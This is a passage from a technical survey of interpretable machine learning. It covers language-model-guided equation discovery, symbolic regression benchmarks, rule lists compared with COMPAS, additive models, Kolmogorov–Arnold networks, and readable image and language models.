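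A language model trained on physics textbooks can use what they say about damped springs, which oscillate and slow down, to skip most of the possible formulas. These systems typically test about 1,000 candidates per problem, while a PySR run tests hundreds of thousands. But on a textbook problem, the model may reproduce the answer from its training data, so newer benchmarks such as LLM-SRBench are designed to exclude equations that a model could have memorised.

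Pang and colleagues argue that even 1,000 candidates is wasteful. A single error score measures how poorly an equation fits the data, but not whether it lacks an oscillation or combines incompatible units. Their system gives the model a report on such faults, decides whether the model should refine the equation or start again, and records what has failed. Compared with earlier methods, it reduced the average error by 55% with one small language model and 37% with another, using 40% of the usual number of candidates.

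Another solution is to score each term separately. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026), the language model proposes about five terms at a time and ordinary regression gives each a weight. The program then sets each weight to zero in turn, without changing the others, and measures how much the error on separate data rises. It keeps the six terms that matter most. This resembles SINDy, except that a language model writes the library as the search proceeds, so the library can stay small even with many variables.

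If two terms are nearly identical, removing either without refitting the other can make both look essential. Saveliev and colleagues report that their selection method remained reliable in tests with such terms. When applied to genomic data, the method suggested a new link between DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, and pauses by the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. A laboratory experiment then supported the link.

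Language models can also direct an older search program. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a team of language-model agents choose PySR's variables, operations and starting formulas, then revise the choices after seeing the errors. On training problems, the researchers optimise the agents' instructions and the order in which the agents work, then reuse the best arrangement on new problems.

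### Programs that predict choices

Psychologists often study learning with *bandit* tasks, in which a person or animal repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. Short hand-made models of these choices are readable, but recurrent networks usually predict the choices better. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch to write models of these choices as programs. For all three species they studied, the programs predicted choices better than the best hand-made models.

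*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) reports that early searches of this kind still fell short of neural networks. The paper's own system, DataDIVER, uses AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch. In AlphaEvolve, a language model edits existing programs. Each program receives the last choice, the last reward and its own memory, and returns a probability for every option. The search used data from half of the subjects, and the scores come from the other half.

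The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a program assigned to the choices the subjects made. For example, a program that assigned probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 to two choices scores √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63, or 63%. The table shows how many percentage points higher the best-fitting programs scored than the other models.

| Subjects | Options | Gain over hand-made model | Gain over recurrent network |
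|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | four keys worth 1 to 100 points | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats | two ports with drifting chances of reward | 0.50 | no significant difference |
| Flies | two odours | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Monkeys | three images, sometimes replaced by new ones | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | two actions, each leading to a reward through a chance event | 1.4 | 0.17 |

Kasenberg and colleagues report an average gain of 4.1 points over the hand-made models, but the five gains in the table average 1.7, and most of that comes from the human data. The comparison with networks is more impressive, because the programs did about as well overall and, on the human data, closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the hand-made model and the network. Their large gain over the network on the monkey data is less informative, because that network did worse than the hand-made model, probably for lack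 of data.

### How readable the programs were

To measure complexity, DataDIVER uses *Halstead effort*, an estimate of how hard a program is to understand:

effort = (d₁ ÷ 2) × (n₂ ÷ d₂) × (n₁ + n₂) × log₂(d₁ + d₂)

Here n₁ counts all the operators in the code, such as plus signs, and n₂ counts all the variables and constants. d₁ and d₂ count only the distinct ones. The line y = a·x + b has an effort of about 29. Adding "+ b − b" to the end doesn't change the result but raises the effort to 99.

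The best-fitting programs averaged 12.7 times the effort of the hand-made models. They were long and repetitive despite their familiar variable names and comments. DataDIVER therefore ran a second search for simpler programs that kept at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the best program's gain over the hand-made model. A language model then rewrote these programs for clarity, and an automatic test compared their outputs before and after the rewrite.

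| Share of gain required | Effort compared with best-fitting program | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.8% | readily understandable |
| 75% | 14% | fully understandable with moderate effort |
| 90% | 30% | often not fully understandable |

So people could not read the programs that matched the networks. On the human data, a program that kept only half of the 5.8-point gain would be almost 4 points behind the network. Even so, the simplest programs were easier to read than the hand-made models and usually predicted better. The researchers, who are experts in this kind of model, judged readability themselves.

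Familiar code can also mislead readers. In the human task, the programs seemed to use a standard learning rule, which moves the chosen key's value part of the way towards the latest reward. When the researchers simplified the code, they found that replacing the old value with the latest reward worked just as well. The values of the other keys drifted towards the recent average reward.

Together these rules predict that a high reward on the last turn encourages a person to press the same key again, but that a high reward from that key several turns ago encourages switching. This is because the key's own value no longer includes the older reward, which still raises the values of the other keys. The standard rule predicts that both rewards encourage repetition. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for the switching pattern in the data and found it. Reading the code had revealed a regularity that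 the standard model missed, though this doesn't prove that people follow the program's rules, especially as the data come from the same experiment.

A search that rewards only accuracy can produce models that make no psychological sense. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, November 2026) added a filter for invalid structures and a step that removes redundant constants. If a model multiplies the reward by a and then by b, for example, only the product ab affects its predictions, so neither constant can measure anything about a person. Without structural checks, the search tended to produce models that violated known constraints on behaviour.

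### Choosing between search and distillation

Each DataDIVER search ran for 100,000 steps, which is practical only because a computer can test a program quickly. If each test were a day-long laboratory experiment, the search would take 274 years. Distillation needs experiments only to train the network, which can then label new inputs without more experiments.

The search also depends on what the language model has read. Some of DataDIVER's prompts asked for ideas common in the literature. Networks can find methods that few people would propose, such as the pizza method for modular addition, and the score would not lead a language model to such a method. However, a network may predict well without learning the law, as the transformer trained on planetary orbits did, and searching directly for programs that fit the data avoids that problem.

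Using a language model to search for programs suits questions about the world but not audits of a trained network, because a program written independently of the network may reach the same answers for different reasons.

Kasenberg and colleagues compared their programs with whole networks, not with formulas distilled from them, so we can't tell from their results which approach produces the better readable model. Distillation may be competitive in this field. *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks with only one to four units often predicted choices as well as larger networks on six tasks. A network with one unit has a single internal number, so a graph can show how each choice and reward changes it. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* describes SPICE, a method that fits recurrent networks as a step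 towards short equations.

The two routes can also work together. When a readable model predicts 60% of choices, the rest may be random or may follow a rule that the model lacks. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (2023) proposes training a network on the same data to find out. If the network reaches 67%, there is more structure to find, and the cases where only the network is right suggest where to look. But a readable model can score higher than the network. On the monkey data, the network's score would have suggested that the hand-made model needed no improvement, but the search then found a better one. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) uses psychological theory for a model's overall structure and networks for the functions that theory leaves open.

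The language model that proposes a program remains opaque even when the program is readable. This hardly matters for a cap set, which can be checked without knowing where it came from. For a model of behaviour, a high score shows only that the program predicts choices, so people still have to judge whether its mechanism is real. *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (Macke, Gedon and Wahl, 2026), published by Anthropic, accordingly treats interpreting a scientific model as a separate task from constraining and building it. The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought* argues that neuroscientists will need new skills to understand models they did not build.

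Earlier models of the monkeys treated a new image as if it came with a bonus reward, which faded as the monkey learned the image's real value. Most of DataDIVER's programs for the monkeys stored novelty and reward separately. Brain recordings could test whether monkeys do the same. If they do, the recordings should show two signals that change at different rates.

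## Success rates on benchmark equations

Benchmarks use known equations, so researchers can check whether a program has found the right one. They can't do this for the rule by which a monkey chooses between images, because nobody knows that rule. Benchmarks also include many equations, which prevents researchers from reporting only the examples that worked.

### Using a network to break up a formula

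In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) assembled 120 equations that many later benchmarks reuse. The set has 100 equations from the Feynman Lectures on Physics and 20 harder ones from other textbooks. Each comes with a table of 100,000 examples, whose inputs are usually random numbers between 1 and 5. A program succeeds if its formula minus the true one simplifies to zero.

The program AI Feynman starts with simple methods. It uses physical units to combine the inputs into fewer variables, fits polynomials, and tries short formulas one by one. If these fail, it trains a network on the table of examples to estimate the output at points missing from the table. The next two tests need these estimates.

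To test for *symmetry*, the program adds the same amount to two inputs. If the network's output stays the same, the formula depends on those inputs only through their difference, so one new variable can replace both. Similar tests detect sums, products and ratios.

A formula is *separable* if it splits into parts with no variables in common. If f(x, y) is a function of x times a function of y, then for any constants c₁ and c₂

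f(x, y) = f(x, c₂) × f(c₁, y) ÷ f(c₁, c₂)

For x²y at x = 3 and y = 4, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, the right-hand side is 18 × 4 ÷ 2 = 36, which matches the true value. For x + y, it is 5 × 5 ÷ 3 ≈ 8.3 instead of 7, so x + y doesn't split into factors, though it passes a similar test for sums. The network is never exact, so the program accepts a mismatch of up to ten times the network's own error. When a function splits, the program treats each part as a new problem and starts again.

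Newton's law of gravitation has nine inputs in this set: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. Dimensional analysis reduces them to six, and two symmetries reduce those to four. The separability test then splits off the ratio of the masses, leaving one problem with one variable and another with three. Polynomial fits solve both, but the program has to invert the output of the second problem first.

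AI Feynman solved all 100 basic equations, and Eureqa, a commercial evolutionary program, solved 71. Udrescu and Tegmark also added random errors to the outputs and increased them tenfold at a time until AI Feynman failed. The following counts group the equations by number of inputs, and 1% noise means errors of about 1% of the output's typical size.

| Inputs | Equations | Solved by Eureqa | Solved by AI Feynman | Solved by AI Feynman with 1% noise |
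|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 16 | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| 3 | 36 | 25 | 36 | 14 |
| 4 | 27 | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| 5 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 1 |
| 6–9 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

The number of inputs predicts difficulty poorly. Eureqa solved an equation with eight inputs that is just the sum of two fractions, but failed on the bell curve, which has one input. The counts also overstate the number of variables in the laws, because the tables treat physical constants as inputs. Planck's law of radiation is listed with five inputs, but only frequency and temperature vary in nature.

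Udrescu and Tegmark had tuned AI Feynman on the 100 basic equations, so the 20 harder ones are a fairer test. AI Feynman solved 18 of them and Eureqa three. One failure was the formula for the power of gravitational waves, whose inverse fifth power made the outputs vary so widely that the network failed to detect the formula's separability. Finding it by trying formulas one by one would have taken about two years. On another published set, made of fairly arbitrary combinations of functions, AI Feynman's success rate was only 66.7%, because such formulas often have no symmetries to find.

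### A close fit and the wrong formula

*Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021) introduced SRBench, which tested 14 symbolic regression methods and seven other machine learning methods on 252 datasets. The 130 datasets with known true equations were tested at four noise levels. The benchmark used the version of AI Feynman from *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020), which was far less sensitive to noise than the original. Without noise, AI Feynman recovered 53% of the equations, and the next best method recovered 27%. AI Feynman's 100% success rate on its own benchmark was therefore a poor predictor of its performance on SRBench, even though most of the equations were the same.

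Another program, Operon, fitted the data almost perfectly but rarely recovered the equation. This can happen because different formulas may be nearly equal over the range of the data. For angles up to 0.5 radians, θ − θ³/6 differs from sin θ by less than 0.1%, but at 3 radians the formula gives −1.5 while the sine is 0.14.

The original equations are no longer very difficult without noise, since the program by Ibata and colleagues recovered all 120 in 2026. The 2025 edition of SRBench is harder. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) tested 25 methods, running each 30 times per dataset. Twelve of the 24 datasets come from science, and most of these are small. Some contain historical measurements, such as Kepler's figures for six planets, and others simulated data with up to 20% noise.

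Only one method, ITEA, recovered one of the established laws. For each law, Aldeia and colleagues also list the formula that came closest to it in accuracy and size. Three of them are:

| Law | True form | Data points | Closest formula | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's third law | period ∝ a^1.5 | 6 | 1.98 · tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Newton's law of gravitation | force ∝ m₁m₂/r² | 30 | 0.34m₁ ÷ (0.83m₂ − 0.09/m₁) + 1.13 | 0.90 |
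| Leavitt's law for pulsating stars | brightness linear in log P | 26 | −0.94 · log P | 0.97 |

The formula for Kepler's law fits all six planets, but it contains tanh, which levels off, so it implies that the orbital period hardly increases beyond a certain distance. The formula for gravity doesn't contain the distance.

Aldeia and colleagues may have made the test harder than necessary by *standardising* the data, which means subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its spread. Standardising keeps a straight line straight, but it turns a^1.5 into a longer expression with extra constants. Leavitt's law, the one success, is a straight line in log P.

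Because the real measurements are noisy, even the true Hubble and Tully–Fisher laws don't reach an R² of 1 on them, so a complicated formula that scores higher than they do is probably fitting the errors. Cava Lab's *SRBench* project page now directs researchers with new methods to the 2025 results instead of those from 2021.

### When the model has read the textbook

Language models have probably seen the Feynman equations many times. If the variables in a problem are "rest mass", "speed" and "speed of light", a model can write the answer without using the data. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Its error on these problems dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, whereas a real search would usually improve gradually.

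Shojaee and colleagues' benchmark of 239 problems tries to prevent models from reciting memorized equations. One of its two methods, used for 111 problems, is to rewrite Feynman equations so that an input and the output swap places. For example, the mass of a moving body is m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²). A rewritten problem might supply the masses and ask for the speed, v = c√(1 − m₀²/m²). The physics is the same, but textbooks rarely print this form. The researchers kept the rewritten equations within the original range of complexity and dropped any that a model could guess without data.

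The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. In chemistry, a reaction's rate is often proportional to the remaining concentration A, which gives the familiar term −kA. An invented term might be kA²/(1 + βA⁴). The language model GPT-4o proposed the terms and judged whether each problem was new, and two experts checked that the equations were plausible.

GPT-4o also scored the answers. It compared the form of each answer with the true equation, ignoring the constants, and agreed with human judges in 94.6% of 130 cases. LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini, the best system at publication, recovered 31.5% of the rewritten equations. Shojaee and colleagues report a best score of 28.1% on the invented equations, but that figure covers only materials science, which has 25 of the 128 problems. Across all four subjects, weighted by number of problems, the best system scored about 13.5%.

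Methods again fit the data much more often than they recovered the equation. In materials science, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini came within 10% of the true value at every test point in 88% of problems, but its equation had the right form in only 20%.

### Scores in 2026

These scores rose quickly. *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes SRHarness, which researchers at Tsinghua University built to help language models search for equations. It gives a model standard tools for analysing data, fitting constants and evaluating formulas. It also keeps a permanent record of every candidate and its evidence, and controls when the search continues, branches or restarts.

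The researchers tested SRHarness on the 111 rewritten equations, then again without the scientific background and the meanings of the variables. Codex, in the table, is OpenAI's coding agent, which can also run with other companies' models.

| System | Names given | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini (2025) | 31.53% | not reported |
| SR-Scientist | 62.16% | 39.64% |
| Codex with DeepSeek-v4-flash | not reported | 20.72% |
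| Codex with GPT-5.5 | not reported | 68.47% |
| SRHarness with DeepSeek-v4-flash | 93.69% | 72.97% |

With the same base model and no names, SRHarness solved 81 problems and Codex solved 23. Most of that difference must come from the tools and record-keeping. SRHarness's lead over Codex with GPT-5.5 is only five problems and may not mean much.

SRHarness solved 81 problems when the variable names were removed, down from 104. Some of the lost solutions may have been recitation, but a scientist would also use the fact that a variable is a speed, so we can't tell from the drop how much was memory and how much was legitimate use of knowledge. Newer models may also have seen LLM-SRBench, which has been public since 2025. The score without names, 72.97%, is therefore better evidence that such systems can find an equation from numbers. For the invented equations, 机器之心 gives only numerical accuracy,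 which was between 78% and 96% outside the training range.

The same group built MechBench, in which an agent must find both the law that relates the observed quantities and the hidden mechanism that produces it, such as the force behind Kepler's ellipses. It has 512 problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, each based on a real mechanism that the researchers altered so that no textbook contains it. To check the agent's mechanism, the researchers use it to calculate something that the law does not determine, such as a planet's acceleration towards the sun. They also exclude problems where another plausible mechanism would produce the same observations.

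On a core set of 80 problems, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol found the law in 35.00% of cases and the mechanism in 13.75%. With the newer GPT-6-Astra, these figures rose to 72.50% and 47.50%. Even agents that received the correct law found the mechanism less than half the time. On the hardest problems, which combine five alterations, GPT-6-Astra found half of the laws but only 12.5% of the mechanisms.

### Systems with several changing quantities

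Nearly all these problems have a single equation, but in a cell, several substances affect each other, so a method has to find an equation for each. For *SysBio-SR*, Rao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 198 published models of biological processes, with 661 equations in total and up to five changing quantities per model. Each method received 512 points from one noiseless simulation, and its equations then had to predict a second simulation from a different starting state.

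Three of the methods describe reactions explicitly, and for these Rao and colleagues also checked whether the equations contained the right reactions. They measured this with F1, which is 1 if a method finds every true reaction and no false ones. KineSelect is their own method.

| Method | Average R² on the second simulation | Systems with R² of at least 0.90 | Average F1 for reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
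| SINDy | 0.033 | 3.0% | not tested |
| LLM-SR | 0.222 | 18.2% | not tested |
| PySR | 0.233 | 17.7% | not tested |
| Reactive SINDy | 0.142 | 9.1% | 0.292 |
| SISR | 0.426 | 32.8% | 0.391 |
| KineSelect | 0.508 | 37.4% | 0.447 |

These results are poor for data without noise. The most successful methods had a large advantage because they search for reactions and apply each one to every substance it affects. If a reaction turns A into B, the amount of A must fall as the amount of B rises. PySR has to find this relationship separately in each equation.

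Even a perfect prediction often came from the wrong reactions. For one model, SISR and KineSelect both had an R² of 1.00 on the second simulation, but SISR's F1 score was 0.43 and KineSelect's was 0.92. Different reactions can produce the same curves. If a substance breaks down by two routes at rates of 0.2 and 0.3, its concentration falls exactly as it would by one route at 0.5.

A method can even predict better while identifying less of the mechanism. With a standard rule for choosing the final model, a version of KineSelect predicted better than SISR (R² of 0.598 versus 0.426) but found fewer of the right reactions (F1 of 0.323 versus 0.391). A selection rule that gives more weight to simplicity raised F1 to 0.447.

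KineSelect's performance depended heavily on the type of reaction. Its F1 was 0.503 for reactions whose rate is proportional to the concentrations involved, but 0.059 for Michaelis–Menten reactions, whose rate levels off as an enzyme becomes fully occupied.

Rao and colleagues don't break down the scores by number of variables, so their results can't show how quickly recovery declines as systems grow. Other benchmarks would not settle this either, because none of the eight they compare has a system with more than six coupled quantities, while a realistic model of a cell may need hundreds.

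### What known equations leave untested

Every equation in these benchmarks has a short form because a person had already written it down. A 90% success rate means that a method finds most short formulas of a certain kind. It doesn't measure how often a short formula can describe a new dataset or a trained network.

Benchmarks also remove some of the work that comes before and after a search. The Feynman tables contain exactly the inputs that appear in each formula, whereas a scientist may have measured fifty quantities without knowing which three matter. When a search returns twenty formulas, the scorer can compare them with the correct one. A scientist has to choose among them without knowing the correct formula, and the most accurate may fit the noise in the data.

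The data can be unrealistic too. According to Aldeia and colleagues, Matsubara and colleagues objected in 2022 that inputs spread evenly over a convenient range don't resemble measurements of the phenomena the equations describe, and proposed more realistic ranges.

Researchers can also tune their methods to a popular benchmark until a higher score no longer means a more useful method, a risk that *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) discusses. Testing the methods on problems from a different field can reveal this. In 2025, Thing and Koksbang tested 12 methods on 28 datasets from cosmology and particle astrophysics, and most of the methods performed poorly.

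## Interpretable models and black boxes compared on the same data

Researchers compare readable models with black boxes by fitting both to the same examples and measuring their errors on held-out cases. The comparison shows how much accuracy a readable model gives up on data that may follow no short law, such as records of patients, loans or arrests. Benchmarks built from known equations can't show this. The readable models are usually *inherently interpretable*, meaning that people can read them as trained, without a second model to explain them.

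Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that always gave the same answer as the black box could replace it. If the explanation agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody knows in advance which one.

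An explanation can match a model's predictions while relying on different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

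The argument about fidelity has a gap, because a perfect copy is useful only if it is short enough to read. The exact program for one four-layer transformer had 16 million lines. The argument also applies only to explanations used alongside a black box, not to readable models distilled from a network to replace it. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from data, which suggests that a network can help to find a good readable model. Rudin also accepts black boxes as tools for analysing data.

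### Three rules and a commercial risk score

According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS uses the answers to 137 questions, including how many of a defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and returns scores from 1 to 10. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules and a default:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
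3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found this list by minimising

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS can prove that its list has the lowest possible score without trying every list, because later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones. If the best list so far has three rules and an error of 33%, its score is 0.36. A list whose first two rules already misclassify 35% of people will score at least 0.37 however it continues, so CORELS discards every list that begins with those two rules. Finding the best list is hard in the worst case, but it took less than a minute on the Florida arrest data.

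Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, found that CORELS's lists were right 66.5% of the time on average over ten splits of the data, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Both figures are low. Predicting that nobody would reoffend within two years would be right for 52% of the 7,214 people in the version of the data used in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* cites an experiment in which untrained people who read short descriptions of defendants were right 62% of the time.

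The tie shows that more than a hundred extra questions added nothing to accuracy. The tie is weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, as Rudin notes, it would probably be readable if its owner published it. She also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as readable ones.

A short model is also harder to use wrongly because it needs fewer inputs. If a score requires 130 answers and clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one error.

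### Why a simple model may exist

Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, call the collection of such models the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which four characters describe the same crime differently. It contains every model f in the class under consideration for which

loss(f) ≤ (loss of the best model) + θ

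Here θ is a small margin that the user chooses. If the best model has an error of 30% and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of up to 31%.

A large Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model. Suppose 1% of 100,000 possible models are in the set, and 526 of the 100,000 are simple. If the simple models are a random selection, the chance that none of them is in the set is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent.

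Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not really a random selection, so they also give an argument based on distance. Models can be pictured as points on a map, with similar models close together. If every point is within a kilometre of a simple model, any region of good models that contains a circle with a radius of one kilometre must also contain a simple model.

However, simple models may be much further apart. For example, no small decision tree closely approximates the parity function, no matter how many large trees compute it. In these proofs, "simple" also means only that a model belongs to a smaller class, so a simple model may still be hard to read.

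Measuring a Rashomon set directly is difficult, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes an easier test, which is to run several very different methods, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they all perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and it is worth searching for a simple model.

### Adding up curves

Rules aren't the only readable form. A *generalized additive model* learns one curve for each input and adds up their values:

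prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For a house, the model might start from a β₀ of $200,000, add $60,000 for the floor area and subtract $15,000 for the distance to the nearest station. A person can plot each curve and see exactly how much each input contributed.

The *explainable boosting machine*, or EBM, builds these curves from small decision trees. It cycles through the inputs many times. At each step, it fits a small tree to the remaining error using only one input, then adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction. The trees for each input add up to one step-shaped curve. The EBM then does the same for selected pairs of inputs, producing a heat map for each pair.

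Additive models fail when the effect of one input depends on others. Suppose the answer is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on and 0 otherwise. If all combinations are equally common, the best additive model predicts 0.5 every time. Adding a term for the pair solves this, but no model limited to pairs can solve the same problem with three switches. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many inputs.

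The curves can also be hard to interpret. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the heat maps from EBMs are often too irregular to check against what experts know, and replaces them with smooth, bell-shaped bumps. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as additive models without feature pairs and approached the accuracy of those with them.

### Fifty-one datasets

In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that an additive model won a prize and that readable models predicted as well as black boxes. A single dataset is weak evidence, though, and larger comparisons are less favourable to readable models.

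*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction problems, with between 500 and 250,000 training examples. It compared 16 models using Elo ratings, where a model rated 400 points above another should beat it on 91% of datasets. An untuned random forest (an average of many decision trees) has a rating of 1,000. Tuning meant trying 200 other settings, and ensembling meant combining the results of several of those settings.

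| Model | Untuned | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 | 7.6% |
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 | 14.9% |

When the 16 models were ranked by their best versions, the EBM came 11th. It was 240 points behind LightGBM, which means LightGBM should win on about 80% of datasets. The two were level without tuning.

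Elo counts wins regardless of their margin. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was than that of the tuned and ensembled model, averaged over the datasets. If the best method has an error of 10, these averages imply errors of about 10.9 for LightGBM and 11.7 for the EBM. The EBM's error is therefore roughly 7% higher than LightGBM's, which may matter a great deal to a bank with millions of customers but very little to a clinic with 500 patients.

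Black boxes have improved considerably since then. Tabular foundation models are transformers pretrained on very large numbers of datasets, many of them artificial. They read a new dataset's labelled examples as context and make predictions without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports TabArena ratings from October 2026, on the same 51 datasets but with 99 entries. The best foundation model was rated 1,957 and LightGBM 1,410, so the foundation model should beat LightGBM on about 96% of datasets. The EBM's gap to the best black box has therefore probably grown. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a foundation model needed about 1/700 of the training time of tuned CatBoost per dataset, not counting pretraining.

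Simpler readable models do worse than EBMs. On BeyondArena, a suite of 142 datasets, Cheng and colleagues report ratings of 908 for tuned and ensembled linear models, 1,150 for LightGBM and 1,429 for the best foundation model.

Better additive models may close part of the gap. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking GA2Ms* that their model, which adds up smooth curves for single inputs and pairs of inputs, ranked in the top third on another large suite, against 29 methods for predicting numbers and 32 for predicting categories. They also report that its additive structure was an advantage over LightGBM when the test data differed systematically from the training data. Formulas distilled from networks sometimes have the same advantage.

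### Networks made of curves

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, stack the curves of an additive model in layers. Each connection has its own learned curve instead of a weight, and the units only add their inputs. The design is named after a 1950s theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable, though those one-variable functions need not be simple.

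Multiplication of positive numbers shows how this works, because

x · y = exp(ln x + ln y)

A KAN can represent the product xy, for positive x and y, with three curves. Two connections apply the logarithm to x and y, a unit adds the results, and a third connection applies the exponential. A person who recognises the curves can read off the formula, and symbolic regression can fit an expression to each unfamiliar curve separately.

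Each curve in a KAN takes more computation than a weight in an ordinary network. *PowerMLP* (2024) compares a KAN of this shape with an ordinary network of similar size. The KAN has 24 adjustable numbers and needs 564 arithmetic operations, while the ordinary network has 25 and needs 36. In *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), a KAN and an ordinary network each had about 815,000 adjustable numbers, but the KAN needed 52.9 million operations and the ordinary network needed 1.63 million.

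*A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) found that KANs were more accurate than ordinary networks of similar size, often by several percentage points, but used more operations. When *KAN or MLP* (2024) controlled for both size and operations, ordinary networks generally did better, except at representing formulas. KANs' advantage on tabular data may come partly from the extra computation.

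Some of the slowness comes from software. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) tested variants that need almost the same number of operations as ordinary layers but ran several times slower, because nobody had optimised the code for their curves.

Large KANs aren't readable. The one with about 815,000 parameters has 784 input pixels, 128 units in its middle layer and 10 outputs, so it contains 101,632 separate curves.

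### Images

A curve for the brightness of one pixel means little, so readable image models need to use larger parts of the image. Rudin describes a *prototype network* that classifies birds. During training, it stores small patches of the photographs as prototypes, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. For a new photograph, it finds the patch most similar to each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each species.

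Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from, though harder to train. They do decide by the weighted sum, but an ordinary network computes the similarities, so a person can see that two patches count as similar but not whether colour, shape or background makes them so.

*Concept bottleneck models*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use named properties instead of patches. One network predicts the properties, such as "grey wings" or "hooked beak", and a simpler model predicts the species from these alone. If the network mistakes a grey wing for a brown one, a person can correct that property and get a new prediction. On bird photographs, the models were a few percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network. They also needed training images labelled with every property, which is expensive in fields where only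 specialists can supply the labels.

### Language

Language models have no agreed list of concepts to use as a bottleneck. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers instead forced most of a transformer's weights to zero during training. Each unit then has few connections, so it is easier to trace how the model performs a task.

For simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of each model as they could without losing the behaviour. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

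One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A person can follow every step of the circuit. One early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head later locates the opening mark and copies its type.

The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers demonstrated readable circuits only for simple behaviours. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that many of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. But one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so explaining each weight would still not explain the whole model.

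Other designs lose less accuracy but are harder to interpret. In *Backpack Language Models* (2023), John Hewitt and colleagues gave each word several fixed vectors, which often correspond to its different senses or uses. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of these vectors, so people can inspect what each one contributes, much like a curve in an additive model. A Backpack with 170 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 124 million. However, an ordinary transformer computes the weights in the sum, and that part remains opaque. The transformers that Friedman and colleagues converted into Python are readable throughout, but they did far worse than ordinary ones on the hardest tasks.

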